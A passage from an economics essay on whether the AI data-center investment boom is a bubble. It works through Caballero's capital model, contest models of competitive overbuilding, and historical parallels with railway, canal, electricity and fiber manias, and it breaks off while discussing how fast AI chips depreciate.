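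The second step is that AI capital does work that people used to do. Normally, each additional machine earns less than the one before, because the same number of workers have to operate more machines. AI capital also acts as labor, so ordinary equipment per unit of labor stays the same and the return on capital stops falling. During this phase, a unit of AI capital earns exactly the wages of the labor it replaces. The phase ends and returns fall again when companies run into limits on data, power or their own ability to reorganize.

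Third, income shifts from workers to the owners of capital, who save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Caballero represents this by assuming that owners like having wealth as well as spending it. When the economy has settled down, the interest rate is:

R = ρ / (1 + θW)

W is the owners' wealth, θ is how much they value wealth for its own sake, and ρ is the return they would require if they valued it only for what it buys. With ρ = 7% and θ = 1, the interest rate is 3.0% if wealth is 1.30 and 2.6% if it is 1.74. Richer owners accept a lower return, so they are willing to hold more capital.

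This saving habit is the crux of the model. If θ were zero, the interest rate would always return to 7%, and the economy would normally have only one level of capital at which it could settle. With a strong enough saving motive and enough useful work for AI, it has two. The numbers in the paper's appendix imply the following:

| Point | Capital stock | Yearly payout on $100 of capital | Payout owners require |
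|---|---|---|---|
| Low resting point | 1.15 | $9.11 | $9.11 |
| AI deployment begins | 1.19 | $8.90 | $9.04 |
| Threshold | 1.28 | $8.90 | $8.90 |
| AI deployment reaches its limit | 1.44 | $8.90 | $8.68 |
| High resting point | 1.53 | $8.56 | $8.56 |

The required payout covers wear and interest. At the low resting point, equipment that costs $100 has a market value of $113, and owners need 5% of that value for wear and 3.04% for interest, or $9.11 in total. Between the low point and the threshold, capital pays less than owners require, so they let it wear out and the economy drifts back to the low point. Above the threshold, capital pays more than they require, so they add to it until the economy reaches the high point, where the capital stock is a third larger.

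Caballero cites one piece of evidence for the interest rate step, Andrews and Farboodi's finding that yields on long-term American government bonds fall around major AI model releases. He interprets the fall as a response to news that AI is advancing faster, which should eventually make the economy richer and interest rates lower. But yields would also fall if the releases made investors expect weaker growth or more danger, so the finding supports the model only weakly.

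### Why well-informed investors don't make the leap

In the July version, investors at the low point can't move to the high point just because they know about it, even though it is better for both groups and can sustain itself. Suppose everyone at the low point understands the model perfectly and investors bid the price above 1.13 in the hope of reaching the high point. Capital starts to grow, but it soon earns less than owners require, so they will hold it only if the price keeps rising to make up the difference. The rising price leads to still more investment, which owners have to fund by consuming less, and eventually they would have nothing left to consume. Investors can see in advance that this path is impossible, so they refuse to pay the higher price on the first day.

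This conclusion is less comforting than Hobart and Huber's. In the two-company example, correct beliefs were enough as long as both companies held them, but in Caballero's July model, investors must expect more than they will get.

Earlier versions were closer to the coordination argument. In a December 2025 draft, Caballero answered "both yes and no" to the question of whether high AI valuations are a bubble. In the January 2026 version, he argued that optimism could carry the economy from the low point to the high one without anyone making an error. If everyone expected the boom to continue, it would, and growth would eventually justify the prices. The danger was that confidence could fall for any reason, even a change of mood, and lower prices would then cut investment and make the pessimists right. This argument was still in the 13 May draft, but by the 11 June draft he had replaced it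 with one based on temporary overvaluation.

The two versions also differ in how owners spend. In the January version, owners follow an approximate rule based on the market value of their wealth. In the July version, they can consume only the income left after paying for investment, so a rise in share prices doesn't let them consume more. That is an improvement, because capital gains don't provide the resources needed to build data centers. But a few months of revision turned a rational boom into one that requires a mistake, so we shouldn't be too confident about which kind the AI boom is.

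### The race against learning

In the July version, investors believe that capital earns an extra return x on top of what it really earns. This need not be foolish. They may have made a reasonable guess about a new technology that later evidence fails to confirm. As the evidence comes in, the belief fades:

x(t) = x0 / (1 + h0 × t)

x0 is the extra return that investors expect at the start, t is the number of years since then, and h0 is how quickly they learn at first. Learning is fast if they were very unsure to begin with or if the evidence is clear. It slows down over time, because each new result adds less to what they already know.

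If investors start out expecting an extra 4% a year and h0 is 0.25, their belief halves to 2% after four years and takes another eight years to halve again. If the boom ends when they expect less than 2%, the economy has four years to install enough capital, or only one year if h0 is 1.

In the model, the minimum belief falls as AI capital accumulates. It reaches zero at the threshold, because from there the high point is worth pursuing even if investors expect no extra return. In the appendix's example, the minimum at the low point is an extra return of only 0.29%. Caballero compares two booms that both start with a belief of 5%. In the first, h0 is 0.05, the belief takes 20 years to halve, and the economy reaches the high point. In the second, h0 is 1, the belief halves within a year, and the boom fails.

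The second boom fails even though the belief behind it stays above 0.29% for more than 16 years, because weak optimism raises prices so little that capital hardly grows. To reach the threshold, the economy needs 11% more capital than at its low point. That takes less than five years if q stays at 1.20, but about 18 years if it stays at 1.15.

Stronger optimism can't always solve this. Owners pay for all investment out of their own income, and in the example they would run out of money if q rose above about 1.21. Capital can therefore grow by no more than about 2.5% a year, so reaching the threshold takes at least four years, however optimistic investors are. Caballero proves that if learning is fast enough, no initial belief that owners can afford to act on will get the economy past the threshold.

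Whether the capital lasts depends on when investors correct their prices. If the economy has passed the threshold by then, prices settle at the level that capital's real earnings support, and owners go on investing. If it hasn't, prices drop abruptly, owners replace only some of the equipment that wears out, and the economy slides back to where it started. Prices end up below their peak in both cases, so the fall in AI shares since October 2026 can't show which path the economy is on. Nobody has measured where the threshold is, if there is one.

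High interest rates during the boom don't show whether it will succeed either. Rates rise in both cases, because companies want to invest more than owners want to save, and they later fall below their original level only if the boom succeeds.

### Who gains and who loses

Workers do surprisingly well in this model. Their wages rise a little before AI spreads, stay flat while it spreads, and rise again once AI has reached its limits and ordinary equipment keeps accumulating. With the appendix's numbers, wages at the high point are about 3.5% higher than at the low point. Output is about 11% higher, so workers' share of output drops from 67% to 62%. Owners of capital consume about 12% more than before.

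If the boom fails, wages return to their original level but never fall below it, so at worst workers lose a temporary raise, which in the example can't be more than about 1%.

The owners of capital bear the risk. During the boom they look rich because the market values their capital highly, but they consume less to pay for the construction. Their investments also earn less than they expected, since the extra return was never real, and they lose more when prices correct. If the boom succeeds, they have a larger capital stock to set against these costs, though Caballero doesn't claim that they come out ahead overall. If it fails, they have paid for equipment that they will let wear out.

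This is almost the ideal version of the optimistic case, because the people who chose the risk bear the losses and everyone else either benefits or ends up where they started. If the economy worked this way, the AI boom would be easier to defend.

### What a real bust would break

Caballero chose the model's numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not fit them to data. In the January example, the capital stock was 3.5 times as large at the high point as at the low point, while in the July example it was only a third larger.

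The July example is also very sensitive to how long capital lasts. At a wear rate of 5% a year, half of the capital is gone after 14 years unless owners replace it. If we raise only this rate, to 5.2%, the high point disappears and every boom ends where it began. If we lower it to 4.8%, the low point disappears instead, and the economy gets rich without any overoptimism. More room for AI deployment would make the high point less fragile, but with the other numbers unchanged it can't exist if capital wears out faster than about 7.4% a year. A chip that lasts five years loses about 20% a year, but this doesn't refute the argument, because the model lumps all capital together, and buildings and power lines last much longer. Still, the lasting benefit depends on owners replacing worn-out equipment for decades after the excitement has passed.

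Some evidence from real booms suggests that the benefit can last. Guerron-Quintana, Hirano and Jinnai (2022), in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Economic Growth*, estimated a different model on American data and concluded that the information technology and housing bubbles together raised American GDP permanently by almost 2 percentage points. They also found that expecting future bubbles discourages investment, and that the economy could have grown faster still if people had believed bubbles would never happen. These results depend heavily on the model, since nobody can observe the American economy without its bubbles. But they suggest that a bubble can be useful once it has started, even if an economy prone to bubbles can be worse off overall.

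I find the model's protection for workers the hardest part to believe. It follows from three assumptions that would fail in a serious bust. Workers in the model own no assets, so they have no pensions or savings to lose. Everyone who wants a job has one, so a fall in investment never puts construction workers out of work. And nobody borrows, so nobody defaults. The model guarantees that wages never fall below their starting level, but that wouldn't help workers who lost their jobs.

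Caballero opens the paper with a remark by the economist John Maynard Keynes that the world had been "enormously enriched by the constructions of the quinquennium from 1925 to 1929". Keynes published this in 1931, in an essay about unemployment. The buildings and power stations of the 1920s were still there, but millions of people were out of work. The model accounts for the lasting construction but not for the unemployment.

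Price falls in the example are also mild. Owners can't afford to push q above about 1.21, so the capital stock as a whole is never valued at more than 7% above its normal level. Technology shares are only one part of a country's capital and usually swing much more than the whole, but even so, the Nasdaq's 78% fall after the dot-com boom was a different kind of event from the falls in the example.

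Debt could even reverse the gains from a successful boom. In the model, a correction does no harm once the economy is past the threshold, because owners have no debt and keep investing at lower prices. Owners who had borrowed heavily might go bankrupt in the same correction. If they or their lenders then stopped replacing old equipment for long enough, the capital stock could fall back below the threshold.

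## Why competing firms can build too much computing capacity

The investors in Caballero's model overbuild because they expect too much from AI capital. Competing companies can overbuild even if their forecasts are right. If a few winners will take most of the market, each company spends partly to make AI more useful and partly to win customers who would otherwise go to a rival. Winning those customers can be profitable for the company, but the sector as a whole gains nothing from it.

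### A race for a fixed prize

Economists call such a race a contest. In the simplest version described by Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, n equal companies compete for a prize that they believe to be worth R, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. The math is the same if the companies split the market in proportion to their spending. Each one spends more until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected prize, which happens when:

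total spending = R × (n − 1)/n

Five companies competing for a $3 trillion prize spend $480 billion each, or $2.4 trillion in total, leaving a surplus of $0.6 trillion. If they all spent half as much, each would still have a 20% chance of winning, and the surplus would triple to $1.8 trillion. But any one of them could then gain about $2 of expected prize by spending another dollar, all of it at the expense of the other four. An agreement to halve spending would therefore collapse without some way to enforce it.

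The companies commit the money before they know what the prize is worth. If it proves to be $2 trillion, the sector loses $0.4 trillion. More competitors make the loss bigger:

| Companies | Total spending | Surplus if the prize is $3tn | Surplus if the prize is only $2tn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.5tn | $1.5tn | $0.5tn |
| 5 | $2.4tn | $0.6tn | −$0.4tn |
| 10 | $2.7tn | $0.3tn | −$0.7tn |

How much companies spend depends on how strongly spending affects the outcome. In the example, doubling a company's spending doubles its odds against each rival. Under the more general formula in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), the five companies would spend only $1.2 trillion if doubling a company's spending multiplied its odds by 1.4. They would spend the whole $3 trillion, leaving them with nothing, if it multiplied those odds by 2.4. AI is closer to the second case if many customers switch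 to whichever model is slightly better. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (2026) considers an extreme case in which the returns to a model's skill grow exponentially. Companies then invest as much as they can finance, and most of them lose money.

Overconfidence can increase spending further. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025) study contestants who overrate the effect of their own spending in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*. Suppose each of the five companies thinks its dollars count for twice as much as its rivals' dollars, perhaps because it thinks it has better engineers. Each then believes it has a one in three chance of winning and spends $667 billion. Together they spend $3.3 trillion on a $3 trillion prize, so the sector loses money even though every company valued the prize correctly. With ten companies, total spending would equal the value of the prize if each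 overrated its own spending by only about 14%. In a race between two companies, overconfidence reduces spending because each feels far enough ahead to spend less. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris also cite laboratory experiments in which contestants spent far more than theory predicts, and sometimes more than the prize was worth.

Data centers can enlarge a market as well as divide it, and Corchón allows for this by letting the prize grow with spending. If every dollar spent adds 20 cents to the prize, the five companies spend $3 trillion, the prize grows to $3.6 trillion, and the surplus is still $0.6 trillion. When spending is only slightly useful, the companies therefore spend more without making more profit. This result would change if each dollar added more than a dollar to the prize, as it might when customers are short of computing power.

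The prize also includes only what the companies earn. Part of the $0.4 trillion they lose would go to customers through lower AI prices and to suppliers such as Nvidia, so society as a whole would lose less than that.

### The BIS model

BIS built its own contest model for its 2026 annual report. The model includes debt and deals in which hyperscalers take stakes in AI labs that promise to buy computing power from them. BIS chose the model's parameters to fit known AI deals and earlier technology booms. It then calculated the sector's surplus (revenue minus capital spending and debt service) for total AI commitments of roughly $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion over 2025–2030. For comparison, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has projected $3–4 trillion for 2030.

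In the model's "AI delivers" scenario, the companies earn all the revenue they hoped for. In its "AI disappoints" scenario, AI's productivity is 50% lower, some partnerships between companies break up, and indebted companies have to sell assets at fire-sale prices. As competition pushes up capital spending, the sector's surplus shrinks and can become negative in adverse conditions.

When the prize is smaller than expected, the sector in the textbook contest loses only the shortfall. The loss is larger in the BIS model because companies still owe interest and may have to sell equipment cheaply at the same time as their competitors. In both models, the sector's surplus excludes gains to lenders, users and buyers of the cheap equipment.

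The working paper *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) compares investment with the level that would be best for society. In its cautious baseline, companies invest about 1.5 times that level, so a third of their investment is excess. When demand for AI is less sensitive to price, they invest about three times that level, because lower prices attract few new customers and extra capacity mostly takes business from rivals.

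The paper also explains how the boom could end. Companies borrow to invest early and get a head start. If revenue then disappoints, they have to sell specialized hardware that few others want, and the more they have borrowed, the more they lose. Larger booms end in deeper busts, and only strong productivity gains from AI can sustain the current boom. The BIS annual report also describes a "protracted investment bust" that begins with a sudden withdrawal of financing.

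The estimate of 1.5 is uncertain because the accounts and deals behind it show how much companies invest and owe, but a company racing its rivals and one simply meeting demand may both build quickly. In passages quoted in PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*, Rungcharoenkitkul calls the potential demand for AI "clearly vast" and says that it could justify a large expansion. He worries about overinvestment "to the extent that contest motives also shape investment decisions". Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* that BIS stops short of calling the boom a bubble.

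One comparison behind the warning is weaker than it looks. Rungcharoenkitkul writes that AI investment is on track to outgrow every earlier boom, relative to its starting point, after only three years. The BIS chart that makes a similar comparison counts only the hyperscalers' capital spending for AI, but it counts all private fixed investment in the United States for the 1920s and all private American investment in computing equipment and software for the dot-com boom. Spending by a few fast-growing companies will nearly always grow faster than investment by a whole economy.

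The assumption that a few winners will take most of the market is also uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead in 2023, but by late 2024 more than a dozen labs had models that beat the original version of GPT-4. If leads keep disappearing this quickly, the prize may be much smaller than the companies think, which would hurt investors but help customers.

### How shortages lead to long contracts

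In the textbook contest, scarce chips and power raise the cost of computing capacity but don't reduce total spending. Chia Der Jiun, the head of Singapore's central bank, said that the race had led to competition for chips and energy and to a rising cost per unit of computing power, according to TechNode Global. If the price of computing power doubles in the textbook contest, each company buys half as much and spends the same amount, because it still needs to keep up with its rivals, and more of the money goes to suppliers.

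Shortages can add to overbuilding. The BIS warns that companies are trying to secure future capacity with long-term contracts, which leave them more exposed if demand falls short. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of needing a data center that costs $10 billion and would then bring in $25 billion. If it can wait until it knows, the opportunity is worth 0.5 × (25 − 10) = $7.5 billion. If everything will be sold out by then, it has to order now, and the opportunity is worth 0.5 × 25 − 10 = $2.5 billion. The company still orders because that value is positive.

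Ten companies in this position order $100 billion of capacity, although on average they will need only half of it. None of them has made a mistake, because the shortage has taken away the option to wait, just as a lack of later funding takes away a startup investor's option to continue. Companies that turn out not to need their capacity can try to sell or rent it to others, but few will want it if demand is weak everywhere.

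Suppliers respond to these orders by building more factories, which take years to finish. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario in which new memory-chip factories open just as demand falls, turning the shortage into a glut. The warning sign would be two consecutive quarters in which AI use grew at a yearly rate of less than about 1.7 times while the prices of the best models fell toward those of cheap ones. The paper doesn't show that this scenario is likely. But because new supply arrives years after it is ordered, a shortage in 2026 is weak evidence that there will be enough demand in 2029.

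Some capacity is already arriving late. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (November 2026) reported that Microsoft faced delays in capacity it expected from outside suppliers. IREN, a specialist AI cloud company, postponed its target of more than $4 billion in annualized revenue to 2027. Such delays prolong today's shortage and push more of the new supply into later years.

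### Do the labs duplicate each other's work?

Defenders of the boom can reply that several companies pursuing the same goal are running several experiments, but this raises the chance of success only if the attempts don't all succeed or fail together. If five attempts each have a 20% chance of success and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If all five are copies of the same attempt, the chance is still 20%.

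Real attempts are probably somewhere in between. Suppose all five labs depend on a shared method that has a 50% chance of working and, if it does, each lab has a 40% chance of success. Each lab still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is 46%. If a first success is worth $1 trillion and the successful labs are equally likely to capture it, the fifth lab's attempt looks like this:

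| | Chance of at least one success | Value added by the fifth attempt | What the fifth lab can expect to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 67% | $82bn | $134bn |
| Shared method | 46% | $26bn | $92bn |
| Identical attempts | 20% | $0 | $40bn |

Variety makes the extra attempts much more valuable, but labs still have a motive to overspend. Even when the attempts are independent, the fifth lab would pay up to $134 billion for an experiment that adds $82 billion, because part of what it hopes to win would otherwise go to the other four. The table leaves out one benefit of duplication. If two labs succeed with the same idea, they compete for customers, who pay less than they would pay a single winner.

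Indirect evidence suggests that the labs' bets overlap a lot. Nearly all leading models are large neural networks of the same basic design, which labs improve with more computing power, more data and further training. Other labs caught up with GPT-4 quickly, which suggests that they could follow a similar approach without a breakthrough of their own. Chia describes the boom as a race to scale and a race to build self-improving models, goals that the leading labs share.

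The firms also differ in important ways. Google uses chips it designed itself, while many rivals depend on Nvidia. Some labs sell access to closed models, while others publish models that anyone can download. Labs also pursue many smaller research ideas that outsiders never see. These differences protect the sector against some failures, such as a problem with one supplier's chips. They offer little protection against shared failures, such as larger models no longer getting much better or customers not paying enough for any of them. The "AI disappoints" scenario is a shared failure.

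The comparison with experiments applies mainly to research and training, but much computing capacity serves customers. Two identical data centers are not wasteful if there is demand for both, so we also have to ask how much capacity customers need.

### The risk of building too little

Technology executives often say they worry more about building too little than too much. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai said the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater for the company, partly because it could find other uses for spare infrastructure. In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in moving too slowly. Wang and Chen note that a cloud company that doesn't invest may lose business customers and its partnerships with AI labs.

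Building spare capacity can make sense for each company and still leave the sector with too much. Suppose a company loses $3 of profit for each unit of capacity it lacks and $1 for each unit it doesn't need. It should build until it has a 3/(3 + 1) = 75% chance of having enough, so it should expect to have spare capacity most of the time. But if $2 of that $3 goes to a rival that serves the customer instead, the sector loses only $1 for each missing unit, so the best level for the sector is a 50% chance of having enough.

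Goswami calls the companies' situation a strategic trap in which heavy investment is the dominant choice for any large firm, but in the textbook contest a firm's best choice depends on how much its rivals spend. If four rivals were already spending $3 trillion on a $3 trillion prize, a fifth company would do best to spend nothing. Companies might therefore drop out if the race became expensive enough, although those with long contracts would find it hard to leave.

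The executives' argument is stronger if every company is short of capacity. A customer turned away by one cloud company then can't easily go to another, so more of the $3 is a real loss. That seems to have been the situation in 2026. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were all short of cloud capacity in the third quarter, according to *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026). Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure services that quarter, and Google's cloud sales were 103% higher than a year earlier (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*). Sales at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48% (The Irish Times, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*), and Microsoft's cloud growth and spending were both accelerating (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

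These figures suggest that companies have not built far more computing capacity than people want to use, but they are weaker evidence that the investment will be profitable. Some of the demand comes from labs that buy computing power with investors' money, and some from people using AI products that sell for less than they cost to run. If investors stopped funding the labs, or the products became more expensive, part of the shortage could disappear even if the technology stayed the same.

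Labs in a race can also use spare chips to train larger models or run more experiments, so overinvestment may not show up as idle machines until the race slows down. The price of computing power when the capacity now under construction opens will be a better test. The executives will have been right to keep building if customers who don't depend on new investment still pay enough to cover the cost of the equipment, but not if owners must keep cutting prices to keep the machines busy.

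## What remains after a bust: canals, railways, fiber and AI data centers

Owners who keep cutting prices to keep their machines busy lose money, but their customers get cheap computing power. Many optimists defend bubbles this way, arguing that although investors may lose everything, the railway, cable or data center remains, and other people can use it for much less than it cost to build. John Turner, who wrote a history of bubbles with William Quinn, says in The Hustle's *What happens when the AI bubble pops?* that technology bubbles tend to do less damage than others, partly because they leave a real product behind.

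Suppose a company spends $100 million on a cable that costs $2 million a year to run. To give its investors a 10% return, it needs to earn $12 million a year. If the market has too much capacity, the company will accept any price that covers the running costs, because an idle cable earns nothing. If it then goes bankrupt and someone buys the cable for $20 million, the new owner needs only $4 million a year to earn the same 10%. The first investors have lost $80 million, and customers may pay a third of the planned price for decades.

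Building cable ahead of demand works well only if the cable lasts until people need it. We also have to ask whether someone would have built it anyway. If a mania brings a railway forward by ten years, we should credit the mania with ten extra years of service, not with everything the line carries over the next century.

### Installation, crash and deployment

The economist Carlota Perez developed the best-known theory of useful busts. In *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble*, Perez (2009) divides the period since 1771 into five technological revolutions, each lasting 50–60 years. During the first two or three decades, which she calls installation, investors put more and more money into the new technology and its infrastructure until a bubble forms and collapses. Governments then reform finance, and control over investment passes from financiers to the companies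 that make things. In the second half, deployment, the technology spreads through the rest of the economy and brings a "golden age". She dates the crashes to 1793 (canals), 1847 (railways), 1890–93 (ports, railways and telegraphs around the world), 1929 (cars and mass production) and 2000 (the internet), with a second internet-era crash in 2007–08.

Perez has only five cases and some freedom in choosing which crashes count. The golden age can also come long after the crash. In her scheme, the one that followed the crash of 1929 began only after the Second World War. A power station built in 1929 was still useful then, but a chip bought in 2026 will probably be scrap after a similar wait, by the mid-2040s.

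AI's place in the sequence is also unclear. Perez considers it part of the information technology revolution but still expects trouble: "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash" (*Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI*, The Irish Times, 2025). *The AI Bubble Question* (Bajarin, 2026) uses her theory to argue that a crash may not come. If AI belongs to the second half of the information technology revolution, the necessary crash happened in 2000. If AI is a new revolution, prices may sink slowly instead of collapsing, because the hyperscalers are paying for most of it out of their own profits and can wait longer than financiers. We therefore can't use the theory to predict whether a crash will come, but we can check what past crashes left behind.

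### What the railway mania built

The British railway mania of the 1840s is the usual example of a useful bubble. It was much larger relative to the economy than the AI boom has been so far. Perez puts railway investment at 7% of national income in 1847, the peak year. The four biggest builders of AI data centers plan to spend a little over 2% of American GDP in 2026, some of it abroad.

*Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) puts railway investment during the mania at about £44 million in 1847, when the national government's entire budget was about £50 million. Relative to the size of the economy, investors spent the equivalent over roughly five years of $4–5 trillion in the United States when the paper was written. Nearly all of the money came from individuals.

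An index of established railway shares fell 64% between July 1845 and October 1849. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned railway shares with an original price of £50. They had risen to £120 but were down to £20 by the end of 1849.

Official forecasts for the new lines had predicted an annual profit of about 7% on the capital. But construction cost about 50% more than planned, revenue was 30–40% lower, and running costs took half of the revenue instead of 40%. For every £100 of forecast revenue, the lines made about £33 of profit instead of £60, on 50% more capital, which implies a return of about 2.5%. Many investors had dismissed the official forecasts as too cautious. Odlyzko estimates that to meet their hopes, railway revenue had to rise from £6 million in 1845 to £60 million by 1850 or 1852. It was £15 million in 1852.

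Britain got a lot of railway for the money. Parliament authorized about 9,800 miles of new line between 1844 and 1848. With the 2,000 miles already open in 1843, that would have made a network of almost 12,000 miles, and about 60% of it had been built by 1852. Companies finished many lines after they had lost faith in them, because the lines would still earn a little once completed.

Trains began running as soon as the lines opened, and the railways lasted. The network grew to about 24,000 miles by the early 1920s, and in 1905 it earned £109 million, or 6% of GDP. In 1845 the writer William Aytoun mocked the mania in a story about swindlers who promote a railway through an empty Highland valley. By 1894, the valley people believed he had used as his model had two railways. The enthusiasts were right about the technology, but many of them needed the traffic to arrive by 1850 for their investments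 to pay off.

Britain would probably have built much of this network without the mania of the 1840s. A smaller mania in the 1830s had already connected almost all the major English cities by 1843. It was also wildly speculative, but *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) shows that its investors made money, which helps explain why people trusted railways so much in the 1840s. Towns kept asking for lines after the 1840s crash. A third mania, in the 1860s, then added about as much track as the second, according to *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022).

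Governments planned the railways in much of Europe, while Britain relied on a bubble. William Quinn says in *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) that this left Britain with a very inefficient network, which still causes problems. The historian Mark Casson measured the inefficiency by designing a better network for 1914. He found that 13,000 miles of line could have done the work of the actual 20,000 and would have cost about 25% less to build, a saving of around 15% of one year's GDP.

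Casson believes that a modest change in government policy in 1845 would have avoided most of this waste. Odlyzko (2016), in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, accepts the estimate of the waste but doubts that planners would have done better at the time. Almost everyone in the 1840s, including the prime minister, Robert Peel, wanted straight lines between big cities, but the railways turned out to depend on short local journeys. Government planners might well have built even more of the wrong lines than private investors did.

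Odlyzko is more critical of the railway mania of the 1860s, telling Harford that it was a disaster for investors and that it is debatable whether society gained more than they lost. By then the most useful routes already had railways, so each new line added less.

### Canals and electricity

Canals show the same difference between main routes and later additions. Parliament authorized about 20 of them in 1793, with a planned capital of around £2.8 million. The Grand Junction Canal, one of that year's projects, connected London to the Midlands by 1805, and boats still use it. Earlier canals had paid well, so someone would probably have built the Grand Junction without a mania. The Hereford and Gloucester Canal, authorized in 1791, did not reach Hereford until 1845, during the railway mania. Part of it closed in 1881 to make room for a railway. Investors in many such rural canals earned little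 or nothing.

In the United States, utilities spent billions of dollars on power stations and lines in the 1920s, and the share of homes with electricity rose from about 35% to 68%. Much of the speculation was in holding companies, which owned shares in utilities and borrowed heavily. The most famous, Samuel Insull's group, collapsed in 1932, and hundreds of thousands of small investors lost money. The power stations kept running, and most of their customers had been using the electricity from the start. Urban demand was growing quickly, so utilities would probably have built most of this capacity without the speculation. Few farms had electricity in 1930, and most got it only after the government began to subsidize rural lines in the mid-1930s.

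### The fiber glut

The closest modern parallel to the AI buildout is optical fiber, the glass strands that carry data as light. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the fiber boom to 1997 and attributes it to changes in technology and regulation. Network builders spent about $30 billion to lay 90 million miles of fiber, according to an article from NYU's Stern School of Business. Odlyzko estimates the total cost of the new American long-distance networks at around $100 billion. Several builders, including Global Crossing and 360networks, went bankrupt.

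Fiber builders overestimated demand, and better equipment added to the excess capacity. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fiber grew about fivefold. New equipment also let each strand carry about 100 times as much data, so potential capacity grew around 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

The price of a fast data link between Los Angeles and New York fell 89%, from $1.8 million a year in 2000 to $194,000 in 2002, according to figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The Dallas Fed calculated that between March 2000 and September 2001, shareholders lost $793 billion on makers of communications equipment, $113 billion on long-distance companies and $150 billion on other communications services.

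Those losses were more than ten times what the long-distance networks cost to build, so most of the loss was a fall in overvalued shares rather than money wasted on construction. The mileage may also overstate the waste. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separates the routes that American companies owned from those they shared through swaps and leases. If two companies swap capacity on each other's routes, both can report a bigger network without building anything. The study finds evidence of excessive building only when it includes these shared miles. But it measures routes, so a company could still have put too many strands into a sensible route or bought too much equipment for it.

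It is hard to say how much of the fiber stood idle. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* (June 2001) gave the highest figure. At the end of that year, Channel Futures (2001) reported that 80% of American fiber was unlit, with no equipment sending light through it. But *Is Fiber Glut Real?* (2001) cited data from the consultancy TeleChoice suggesting that more than 63% of the routes between major cities were at or near capacity.

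These figures can all be right because they measure different things, a problem raised in Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* Some count unlit strands, and others measure how full the lit ones were. If companies light 20% of their strands and use 10% of the possible channels on each, they are using only 2% of what the cable could carry, even if every channel in use is full. Companies also had good reasons to lay spare strands. The glass is only a small part of a network's cost, as Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* explains, and laying extra strands at the start is much cheaper than digging a second trench later. But there was still a glut. The same article cites an estimate that traffic filled only 5–15% of the capacity that was fully equipped and ready to use.

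In late 2001, TeleChoice forecast that in two of its three scenarios the unlit fiber would run out within three years. Bajarin writes that the fiber was in full use by 2010 but gives no evidence for the date. Unlit fiber stayed usable until it was needed because it requires little maintenance and its owners could later attach the latest equipment to it. Internet traffic was growing fast, so the network companies would have built some of this fiber without a bubble, but they would have built it later and needed fewer strands with newer equipment.

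### What AI infrastructure is worth after three years

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist L. Randall Wray (2026) writes that the dot-com boom left infrastructure that later proved useful, but that the AI bubble "will leave behind waste and destruction". How much useful infrastructure the AI boom leaves depends largely on what companies buy. In October 2025, Alphabet's finance chief said that about 60% of its spending on technical infrastructure was going to servers, the computers that hold the chips, and about 40% to data centers and networking equipment.

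Suppose a company spends $100 billion in these proportions, with $60 billion for chips and servers that last five years and $40 billion for buildings and power equipment that last 25 years. If each asset loses the same amount of value every year, then after three years:

Chips and servers: $60 billion × 2/5 = $24 billion

Buildings and power: $40 billion × 22/25 = $35.2 billion

After three years, about $59 billion of the original $100 billion is left. By the same rule, $32 billion is left after five years and $24 billion after ten. If the company had spent the money on fiber that lasts 25 years, $88 billion would be left after three years and $60 billion after ten.

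The $41 billion lost in the first three years is not all waste, because the chips were working during that time. And $59 billion is what would be left by age alone. A bust could come with weak demand, or with new chips that make the old ones obsolete early:

| Value left after three years | Chips and servers | Buildings and power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age alone | $24bn | $35bn | $59bn |
| Chips last only three years | $0 | $35bn | $35bn |
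| Weak demand halves all values | $12bn | $18bn | $30bn |
| Both | $0 | $18bn | $18bn |

Even the first row may be slightly too high, because Alphabet's 40% includes networking equipment, which wears out or becomes obsolete much sooner than a building.

A railway could still be useful if traffic took decades to arrive, but an AI data center loses most of its value within a few years. A short glut would give researchers and startups a lot of cheap computing power. After a five-year glut, mostly the buildings would be left. The lasting benefit in Caballero's model depends on owners replacing what wears out, and chips need replacing several times before a railway needs new track.

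### How long chips last

The companies disagree about how long their equipment will last. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five because of the pace of progress in AI, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half years. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the big technology companies of overstating their profits by assuming long lives for chips that Nvidia replaces with a better product every two or three years.

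A chip can remain useful long after it stops being worth buying. The owner has already paid for it and will keep it running as long as rental income covers electricity, repairs and space. A server with Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022, uses roughly 1.3 kilowatts per chip, or perhaps 1.7 with cooling. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity including cooling costs about 17 cents an hour per chip.

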